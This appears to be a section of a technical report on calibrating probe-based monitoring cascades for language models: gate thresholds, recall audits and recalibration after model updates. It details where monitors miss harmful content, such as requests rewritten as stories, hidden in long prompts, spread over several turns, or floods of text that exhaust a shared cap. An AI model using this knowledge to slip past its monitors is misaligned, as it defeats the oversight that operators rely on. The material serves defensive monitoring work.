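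∂C/∂(log r₁) = ∂C/∂(log r₂) = … = λ

At the optimum, every gate that isn't left open saves the same amount of compute, λ, per unit of log recall lost. A gate should stay open if it can't save that much at any threshold.

The poisons gate on the path to nerve agents is such a gate. In the examples so far, it misses 5% of the occurrences that reach it and lowers the pass rate from 9% at the substances gate to 1%. Only about six concepts sit beneath a gate at this level in a hierarchy shaped like *sumo-wordnet-v4*, so leaving the poisons gate always open would add at most half a probe run per token. The gate therefore saves only about 0.1 probe runs per token for each 1% of recall lost. Removing it would raise path recall by up to about 4.5 points, like the perfect gate considered earlier.

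A gate high in the hierarchy is usually the opposite case, since hundreds of probes may depend on it. Giving every gate the same recall target, as in Viola and Jones's face detector, is therefore unlikely to be efficient for a concept hierarchy.

In practice, the operator can apply the rule step by step, using unlabelled traffic and some spare positives:

1. Start with every gate open.
2. For each gate, calculate how much compute a slightly higher threshold would save and how much log recall it would give up.
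3. Raise the threshold that saves the most compute per unit of log recall.
4. Recalculate the figures for the other gates and repeat.

Kramár and colleagues use a similar procedure to set the two thresholds on their probe for cyberattack requests. They start by sending every prompt to the language model, then move prompts to the probe from either end of its score range, always choosing the end that adds the least error per language-model call saved. The two ends don't affect each other, so this finds the best trade-off for the data at hand, provided the system may also choose randomly between two settings. On a path of gates, tightening an upper gate reduces the traffic that a lower gate could save, so the stepwise search is only a good heuristic.

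The search produces a list of threshold combinations, ordered from most lenient to strictest, in which no threshold decreases from one combination to the next. This fits well with the one-setting procedure for bounding path misses, because the list can serve as the rule fixed in advance, and the calibration positives determine how far along it the path may go. A poor estimate from a handful of spare positives then only wastes compute.

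No probes run beneath the leaf probe, so giving up recall there saves no probe compute. But raising its threshold reduces alarms, and each alarm may trigger a compute-intensive check. The operator can count this check in the compute formula as one more stage beneath the leaf. McKenzie and colleagues put a language-model monitor's compute at about six orders of magnitude above a probe's. If the check is such a monitor, raising the leaf threshold enough to cut alarms from 1% of responses to 0.4% would save the equivalent of about 6,000 probe runs per token, far more than any gate in these examples saves.

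In this case, giving the leaf probe most of the miss limit is worth the extra positives. If alarms are only logged, the gates should get most of the limit instead.

### Always-run lists

Suppose a gate has 1,000 child probes, all with the same cost. At its current threshold it has 99% recall for the protected concepts beneath it and a pass rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold would raise recall to 99.9%, but the pass rate would rise to 10%. If 20 of the children are protected, the operator has three options:

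| Option | Child probes run per token | Protected occurrences lost at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | 20 | 1% |
| Lower the threshold | 100 | 0.1% |
| Keep the threshold and always run the 20 protected probes | about 40 | none |

The second option adds 80 runs per token and raises recall by 0.9 points. The third adds about 20 and removes the gate's misses. Its total is 39.6 runs per token because the other 980 probes still run on 2% of traffic.

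Moving m probes to the always-run list adds m × (1 − π) runs, where π is the gate's pass rate. Loosening a gate with N children adds N times the increase in its pass rate, also in runs. In this example, the list uses less compute than loosening the gate for up to 81 protected probes. It also removes misses at every other gate on their paths, which loosening one gate can't do.

As with food tampering, the operator can then raise the gate's threshold to suit the remaining concepts, which may offset some of the compute the list adds. The leaf probe's threshold can rise too, because the whole miss limit α is available for the leaf probe instead of being split with the gates.

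For most cascades of small probes, the best option for protected concepts is probably to run their probes on every token, without a gate. Doing this for HatCat's nine safety additions, plus deception and manipulation, would take about 3.7 million multiply-adds per token, or 0.09% of Gemma's forward pass. Saving that little compute doesn't seem to justify gate misses on deception.

The main drawback is more false alarms. A gate keeps most unrelated traffic from reaching the leaf probes behind it, so they can't raise alarms on that traffic. If each of the 20 protected probes falsely flagged 0.1% of the responses that the gate used to stop, together they could add false alarms on up to 2% of all responses. The actual increase may well be smaller, since text unrelated to the parent concept often doesn't resemble the child concept either. The operator can measure the actual increase on unlabelled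 traffic before changing anything.

Always-run lists are also unattractive when each item takes a lot of compute. A language model that reads every response can use as much compute as the model it monitors. A first stage then has to discard most traffic, and the main question is how much recall it loses by doing so.

### Caps on open branches

The formula gives the average compute per response, but some responses will open far more gates than others. Engineers often limit the worst case by capping the number of branches that can open. For example, a top-k rule opens only the k highest-scoring gates on a level.

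Probabilistic label trees, which assign documents labels from very large label sets, commonly use beam search. Each node estimates the probability that at least one label beneath it applies, given that at least one label beneath its parent does. The system multiplies these estimates down each path and keeps only the b most probable nodes at each level.

A cap on open gates can break a recall bound because a gate must then outscore other gates as well as pass its own threshold. Suppose a cascade may open three gates per level, and a long response about farming mentions a nerve agent in one sentence. The substances gate scores 0.55, above its threshold of 0.42, but stays closed because the gates for plants, animals and weather all score higher. If the cap causes such a miss on 4% of nerve-agent occurrences, a path whose thresholds satisfy a 5% limit could miss up to 9%.

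Beam search is especially likely to miss rare concepts because it keeps the most probable labels, and a rare concept can remain improbable even when the evidence for it is strong. If a concept occurs in one response in 10,000, evidence that multiplies its odds by 500 raises its probability to only about 5%. A common topic with weak evidence could easily rank above it.

Caps also undermine the proof behind the one-setting procedure, because that proof assumes that lowering the thresholds never removes a flag. With a cap, lower thresholds may open another branch whose probes score higher than those on the nerve-agent path, so the cascade can lose a detection it would have made at higher thresholds.

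The operator can repair the procedure by making the cap part of what it calibrates:

1. Fix the cap, the method of ranking gates and the rule for ties before looking at the calibration positives.
2. Run every gate that could compete for a place, not just those on the path, on each positive.
3. Record T as the highest setting at which the complete cascade flags the positive and also flags it at every lower setting.
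4. Apply the one-gate rule to the values of T, as before.

With this definition, the cascade can miss an occurrence at setting t only if T is below t, so the bound holds again. The bound may be conservative, because the cascade still catches some occurrences at t whose T is lower. A positive that the cap excludes at the most lenient setting has no T, so the operator has to assign it the lowest value. With only 59 positives, one such case rules out a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The operator then needs a wider cap and new positives to test it on.

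The calibration positives also need to resemble real responses in length and variety. If they are all short passages about nerve agents, few other gates will compete, and the cap will seem harmless.

A cap shared between users is harder to calibrate. If the system can check only a fixed number of responses per minute, whether it checks a particular response depends on what other users are sending at the time. Misses would rise at busy times, and an attacker could cause them by flooding the system with high-scoring text. Delaying the excess checks is safer than dropping them if a late detection is still useful.

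Exempting protected concepts from the cap avoids most of these difficulties. Their gates open whenever their scores reach the thresholds, and the cap limits only the rest of the hierarchy. If the protected probes are already on the always-run list, the exemption adds no compute.

### Measured costs in language-model monitoring

Published monitoring cascades mostly put a low-compute classifier in front of a higher-compute one that detects the same thing. They provide better evidence about compute use than about missed rare concepts.

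Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons offer a good check on the cost formula. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an early version with two language-model classifiers. The first reads every exchange between user and model, at about a third of the cost of the second, and sends about 10% of traffic on. If the second classifier's cost is 1, the formula gives

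0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The escalation threshold therefore has little effect on the total. Doubling the share escalated from 10% to 20%, to miss fewer attacks, would raise total compute by only 23%.

The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage and combines a probe with an external classifier in the second. If the first-stage probe took no compute and nothing else changed, total compute would fall from 0.43 to 0.10, a factor of 4.3. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of 8, so the second stage must also use less compute per run or run less often than before. The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of their earlier single classifier, which read everything. In a test on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

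Testers measured robustness by trying to get around the safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The single classifier had 2 of these in 226,000 attempts, and the two-model cascade had 5 in 569,000, which is nearly the same rate. But with only two events, the single classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about a ninth of the observed rate to three and a half times as high, so the comparison can't show that adding the first stage didn't weaken the safeguards. In more than 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

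Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, this implies that about 2% of prompts went to Flash, if those prompts were of average length. The lowest-error setting described earlier sent about 8%, although an appendix gives about 3%.

McKenzie and colleagues report a smaller reduction in compute. Their cascade typically matched a language-model monitor with a third to a half of the compute. For example, it did as well as a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B while sending that model only 40% of cases. Even a monitor that was worse than the probe could improve the combined result, which suggests the two make different mistakes. The cascade came close to matching the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with far less compute.

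These savings may not carry over to real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues escalate cases with scores around the median. On their balanced test sets, the median falls between the two classes, where the probe is least certain. If only one response in 10,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary harmless responses, and the system would use its language-model calls on those. A fixed score range, like the one Kramár and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

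*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which every stage is built from activations. The first stage is a linear probe for harmful prompts. Later stages add terms that multiply two activations together, then three, and so on up to five. Each added term takes about 64 times as much arithmetic as the linear probe. The system stops as soon as the score is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ.

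At medium to high τ, the cascade often did about as well as running every term, while using only slightly more compute than the linear probe. Running every term raised F1 on the test prompts by only 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points over the linear probe, depending on the language model. An operator who mainly wants to save compute could reasonably stop at the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues use the same threshold τ for both exits, although only the lower exit can miss harmful prompts. On real traffic, nearly all the compute goes to harmless prompts, so the lower exit also determines how much compute the cascade uses. A separate τ for each exit would be better.

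### Recall on subtypes in these studies

Kramár and colleagues come closest to reporting recall on subtypes, giving separate miss rates for five forms of cyberattack request. The table shows these rates for their selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each used alone.

| Form of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
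| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's overall test error was only 2.64% because it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. If the same threshold were used for a gate, more than four in ten of the attacks rewritten as stories would never reach the next stage. A lower escalation threshold would let more of them through to that stage, but these figures don't show how many.

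The five categories also describe how an attacker words a request, not what the request asks for, so the probe's training data could lack a rare kind of cyberattack with little effect on any row of the table.

Oldfield and colleagues divide harmful prompts by subject for one model, Gemma 3 27B. They found that, for certain models and categories, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10%, far more than the overall F1 scores suggest. Those comparisons ran a fixed number of terms on every prompt, so they don't show what share of each category the cascade would have dismissed after the first stage.

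McKenzie and colleagues separate their results by dataset, such as medical notes or conversations about mental health, and each dataset may contain many kinds of high-stakes situation. Some of their hand-written tests are more informative about gates. They found that putting a harmful request inside an innocent one, such as a question about harassing people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary, could lower the probe's score.

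Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of their early cascade so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. This target applies to the examples as a whole. Their vulnerability rates also combine eight questions about four classes of weapon, so a low rate doesn't give the recall for nerve agents or any other single concept.

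## Checking that recall holds in deployment

When a gate rejects a response that contains a protected concept, the leaf probe never runs, no alarm goes off, and the logs look the same as for a harmless response. Reviewers annoyed by false alarms will ask for a fix, but nobody complains about misses. A cascade that has lost half its recall may even seem to have improved, because it raises fewer alarms. To find misses, the operator has to search the traffic that the gates rejected.

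### Random audits

In the simplest audit, the operator takes a random sample of all responses, runs every probe on them regardless of the gates, and has people label them without seeing the scores. The operator then estimates path recall as the share of labelled occurrences that the live cascade flagged. The extra probe scores show which gate stopped each missed occurrence. The binomial limits from calibration apply here too, so 59 occurrences with no misses support an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

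Rare concepts make this very slow. The table assumes 10 million responses a day and a 1% audit.

| Prevalence | Occurrences per day | In the audit per day | Days to collect 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 59 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.1 | 590 |

In the last row, people would also have to label 59 million responses, and the operator would probably replace the model before they finished.

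The labels used to audit recall must come from something other than the leaf probe, such as people or a language model that reads the text. Checking only the audited responses that the leaf probe flags when it runs without gates would save labelling, but it can't detect the leaf probe's own misses. If the probe falsely flags 0.1% of responses, this leaves about 100 a day to check instead of 100,000. But suppose the leaf probe would catch 700 of 1,000 occurrences, and the gates let 665 of those 700 through. This audit would give a recall of 95%, while the path's true recall is 66.5%. If a language model does the labelling, people should check a sample of the responses it rejects, because it also misses some occurrences.

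An operator can store prompts and answers and run the audit later, when computers are idle, provided the same model version is still available. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) passed stored text through the same model again, and their monitors did almost as well as on the original activations. Those monitors were trained additions to the model, not small probes, but different hardware doesn't seem to affect probes much either. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran one model on two kinds of GPU. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet a probe's false positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

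### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below a threshold than far below it, so labels spent there find more of them. The operator corrects for the uneven sampling with weights. If a response had probability q of entering the sample, it stands for 1/q responses:

estimated recall = (sum of 1/q over flagged occurrences) / (sum of 1/q over all occurrences found)

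For example, suppose a cascade flags 970 real occurrences, reviewers confirm them all, and 9 million responses go unflagged. Of the unflagged responses, 90,000 scored just below a threshold. The operator labels 10% of those 90,000 and 0.1% of the rest, or about 18,000 responses. If labellers find three occurrences near the threshold and none elsewhere, the operator estimates 30 misses and 97% recall.

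Finding one occurrence in the low-scoring group would have added 1,000 to the estimated misses and reduced the recall estimate to 48.5%. Even with none found there, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3,000 misses, which would put recall at 24%. Weighted sampling finds misses near the threshold efficiently, but it needs a lot more labels to rule out a large number of misses far below the threshold.

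Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, developed a method that chooses the sampling rates as it goes. Their problem was checking software that matches database records describing the same entity, where non-matches can outnumber matches by more than 3,000 to one. OASIS works as follows:

1. It groups the items by score.
2. It estimates the share of true matches in each group.
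3. It samples the next item with probabilities that should give the most precise final estimate.
4. It asks for a label, updates its estimates and repeats.

For estimating recall, the formula for the ideal sampling rate reduces to R√p for unflagged responses and (1 − R)√p for flagged ones, where R is recall and p is the probability that the response contains the concept. At 95% recall, an unflagged response should therefore be sampled 19 times as often as a flagged one with the same p. Because the rate grows with the square root of p, a response 100 times as likely to contain the concept is sampled only ten times as often, so the sample is less concentrated near the threshold than one might expect.

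OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than competing methods for the same accuracy, although that figure is for a measure that combines precision and recall. Marchant and Rubinstein also show that sampling only at the ideal rates may leave some items with no chance of selection, in which case the estimate may never approach the truth. They prevent this by mixing in a small share of purely random sampling. They also warn that filtering out unlikely items before sampling creates a hidden bias. An operator who samples only the band below the threshold introduces this bias, which no weights can correct.

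The proof applies as the number of labels grows, so the method estimates recall but doesn't bound it at a stated confidence. The method also depends on a useful gate score. If a gate scores food tampering like unrelated text, its misses won't lie just below the threshold. Grouping the rejected responses by the leaf probe's score would probably find more of these misses, though some random sampling is still needed to find those the leaf probe also misses.

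### Seeded positives

The operator can insert known examples of the concept (seeds) into the traffic and record how many the cascade flags, rather than wait for rare occurrences. With 59 seeds, this takes minutes however rare the concept is. The seeds should enter where user requests do, so that the test also covers truncated inputs, caps on open branches and software faults. If the concept concerns the model's own responses, each seed has to be a stored response that the system passes back through the model, because rerunning the original prompt may produce a different response.

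The recall estimate is the share of seeds that the cascade flags, and its bias depends on where the seeds came from. Synthetic text and past detections both tend to be easier to flag than real occurrences, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of high recall on real traffic.

Seeds are much better at revealing a change in recall. Running the same 200 seeds before and after an update cancels out differences in their difficulty. If the updated cascade misses ten seeds it used to catch and catches none it used to miss, that result would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

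Shire and Kim tested something close to this. They kept 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three harm categories and measured the largest fall in detection in any category after a model update. In one experiment, they trained updates to make a probe miss a single category. In three of the five versions for one category, detection fell by at least ten points, but the fall was not apparent from AUROC or the estimated false positive rate. It was apparent in all three when they measured detection on the labelled prompts. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing those results, so it may work less well elsewhere. Using the largest fall instead of the average seems right for protected concepts, because an average could hide the loss of one.

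### Stopping tests from legal and medical review

Lawyers searching a company's files and medical researchers screening published studies have a similar problem. Software ranks the documents, and people read those most likely to be relevant, then must decide when to stop without reading the rest. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) examines the rules for making that decision. Parties in legal cases have faced sanctions for missing the recall they had promised.

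One common test samples the discarded responses and estimates elusion, the share that contain the concept. When a concept is rare, low elusion is weak evidence of high recall. Suppose the gates discard 9 million of a day's 10 million responses, and the day's traffic contains ten occurrences. If a sample of 3,000 discarded responses contains no occurrences, elusion is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But 0.1% of 9 million is 9,000, so the test would pass even if the gates had discarded all ten. Showing that the gates discard no more than 5% of occurrences would take a sample of about 54 million discarded responses, which is several days' traffic.

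Reviewers often repeat such a test until it succeeds, sampling the discarded documents and resuming the review whenever they find anything relevant. Lewis and colleagues explain that this is biased, because the review is more likely to stop when a sample happens to look good. The same bias would affect an operator who keeps adjusting a cascade and testing it on 59 new positives. If the adjustments do nothing and the true miss rate stays at 5%, each test has a 4.8% chance of finding no misses, and the chance that at least one of ten tests finds none is 39%. Allowing for ten tests in advance requires 104 positives per test, the same number as for a search over ten combinations of thresholds.

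A subtler version of this bias arises when reviewers watch a recall estimate and stop as soon as it reaches the target. With a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, Lewis and colleagues' formula gives an expected recall of about 45% when they stop.

Their own rule avoids the bias. Reviewers draw a random sample of r relevant documents before starting and stop once the review has found j of them. They calculate j from r, the recall target and the confidence level, using the same binomial sum that sets a gate's threshold in the Neyman-Pearson rule. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the review has to find 14 of 14 sampled documents, 21 of 22, or 28 of 30.

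Sample sizes between these steps are wasteful. With 21 documents, the review still has to find every one, which is harder than finding all of 14. The same applies to a cascade with a 5% miss limit, where tests on 59 and 80 positives both allow no misses. A path with a true miss rate of 3% passes the test on 59 positives 17% of the time, but the test on 80 only 9% of the time. A test on 93 positives allows one miss, and the same path passes it 23% of the time. An operator should therefore use 59 or 93 positives rather than 80, and should expect a path that meets the limit to fail small tests often.

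Lewis and colleagues also point out that one labelling error can decide the result when the rule requires finding every sampled document. They assume that different people label the sample and carry out the main review. An audit of a cascade should separate those jobs too, because people who regularly review the cascade's alarms may come to judge the concept by the kinds of examples it flags.

Rare positives are still hard to collect. In one test category with a prevalence of 0.24%, random sampling yielded about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. At a prevalence of one in a million, it would yield about a million.

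### Locked thresholds on new cases

Gao's alarm-policy study (October 2026) shows what can happen when someone calibrates a threshold properly, locks it and applies it to new cases. It covers four settings: high-stakes requests, a model's refusals, an AI agent that may obey instructions planted in its input, and a web agent that may fail its task. The limits apply to false alarms, at 95% confidence. Each pair of figures in the table gives false alarms, then the share of positives detected, for monitors that use only activations.

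| What the monitor predicts | Independent calibration negatives | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%; 50.0% | 2.0%; 64.6% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%; 71.9% | 8.7%; 77.8% |
| Obeys planted instructions (last token) | 100 | 0.803 | 0%; 5.3% | 18.7%; 52.6% |
| Obeys planted instructions (average over tokens) | 100 | 0.922 | 0%; 0% | 0%; 10.5% |
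| Web agent fails its task | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Combining activations with a model that reads the text raised detection of high-stakes requests to 64.2% and 74.2% at the two limits. Both figures are below the 80% that Gao had required in advance, and every other monitor in the study also fell short of 80% at the 5% limit.

In the fourth row, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. This is probably partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while false alarms were counted per case. Each case contained up to ten attempts, and a high score on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, ten independent safe attempts would cause a false alarm in 40% of cases, so the threshold for whole cases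 has to be much stricter. The test was small (Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases), but detecting none of 38 still puts the true detection rate below 7.6% at 95% confidence.

The thresholds for 10% false alarms failed differently. The last-token monitor's rate was 18.7%, which, as noted earlier, is evidence that the calibration and test cases differ. A monitor that read only the text and a combined monitor both reached 20.0%, so the problem isn't limited to monitors that use activations. The errors were also uneven. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where its rate was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall.

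For the web agent, which had too few negatives for any threshold, Gao records an abstention and not a false-alarm rate of zero.

The study does not guarantee a limit on misses, and the table reports only measured detection rates. The same calculation can bound misses if positives and negatives are swapped, but that bound can fail for the same reasons. A path calibrated to miss at most 10% of occurrences could miss nearly 20% if new occurrences differ from those used for calibration as much as Gao's test cases did. Gao could measure the excess because the test cases had labels, but in a deployed cascade nobody would notice it until someone audited the rejected traffic.

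### Changes that void a calibration

A calibration applies to one model, one set of probes and one population of occurrences. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect recall, but a change in the kinds of occurrence or in the probes' scores can.

A new model version is the best-studied case. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and applied them unchanged to modified versions. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8–3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Recall fell more than AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUROC was 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was nearly 12 points.

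Shire and Kim froze the threshold as well as the probe, as an operator would. In 11 of their 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or halved, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Four of the comparisons show how differently updates can behave:

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
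| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In a gate, the first two updates would waste compute but reduce misses. The last would halve recall. An operator could notice that drop without labels, because the gate's pass rate on a stored sample of ordinary traffic would probably fall sharply too. But recall can also fall while the pass rate stays steady. In the Qwen update, detection fell by 4.6 points, nearly all of a 5% miss limit, while the false positive rate hardly changed.

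Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate by recalibrating the threshold on stored harmless prompts. For a gate, this would restore the compute budget but not the limit on misses. To restore that limit, the operator has to run the calibration positives through the new model and recalibrate the thresholds on their scores. Existing labels are enough if the concept is in the user's text. If it is in the model's own behaviour, as with deception, the operator needs new positives, because the old ones show how the old model behaved.

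**A retrained or repaired gate** needs the same treatment. Duan repaired probes without labels by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones, and an AUROC-based test counted the repair as successful in all 111 damaged cases. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false positive rate at the frozen threshold off by a factor of more than 1.5, in either direction. A repaired probe can therefore rank examples well and still need a new threshold, set on positives not used in the repair.

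**Longer contexts** can make a probe miss far more requests even when the model stays the same. Google DeepMind's attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, missed 10.0% of short cyberattack requests. It missed 87.9% when Kramár and colleagues hid requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The miss rate of a linear probe that averaged over tokens rose from 13.7% to 99.1%. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. An operator who raises the context limit should assume the old calibration no longer holds for the longer inputs.

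**New topics, languages or products** change the occurrences themselves, as probably happened between Gao's calibration and test cases. These changes are the easiest to overlook, because users can start asking about something new without any release. Smaller technical changes count too, including a new system prompt, a different chat format, or a different cap on open branches. None of these guarantees covers inputs chosen to evade detection, since they don't come from the population that supplied the calibration positives.

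### A recalibration schedule

There is no standard schedule, but this is a reasonable place to start:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Run the seeds and compare each gate's pass rate with its usual range |
| Every week | Label a random sample of traffic and a weighted sample of rejected responses |
| Before changing the model, a probe, the input format or the context limit | Rescore the calibration positives, set the thresholds again and compare seed results |
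| Every quarter | Test the locked thresholds once on newly collected positives |
| After a failed test | Move the leaf probe to the always-run list until the path has a new calibration |

If four quarterly tests split a combined δ of 5% equally, each gets 1.25% and needs at least 86 new positives. Many protected concepts won't appear that often in a quarter. The operator can then test once a year on 59 new positives, or report that the limit dates from the last calibration and has since been checked only with seeds.

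New positives should gradually replace old ones in the calibration set, because old ones represent what users were doing at the time. The operator should use date, never score, to choose which ones to replace.

### The record an auditor should ask for

An auditor who sees only a recall figure can't judge whether it still holds. For each protected concept, the record should contain:

- the definition of the concept, the unit on which misses count, and the rule for combining tokens
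- α and δ, with evidence that the operator fixed them before seeing any scores
- the number of independent calibration positives, their sources and dates, who labelled them, and a check for overlap with the training data (Gao found that 207 of 969 test requests in the refusal setting also appeared in the training set)
- the procedure for setting the thresholds, the number of combinations tried, the thresholds themselves, and whether a score equal to the threshold fires
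- the exact versions of the model and probes, along with the input format, context limit and any cap on open branches
- the sampling probabilities for every audit, the source of its labels, and the misses it found at each gate
- every test since calibration, including failed ones, and what the operator changed afterwards.

The record should also list separately the miss rate the operator allows, the upper limit the calibration sample supports, and the miss rate measured in later tests. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) follows this practice for an image classifier that may decline to answer. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted answers and 1,000 calibration images, one score gave an error rate of 2.05% on one test set, but the rate on a future set could be higher. With only 250 images, some scores couldn't certify any threshold, and Gogulapati reports those as "not certified" instead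 of reporting an error rate of zero. The record should also mark a protected concept with too few positives as "not certified".
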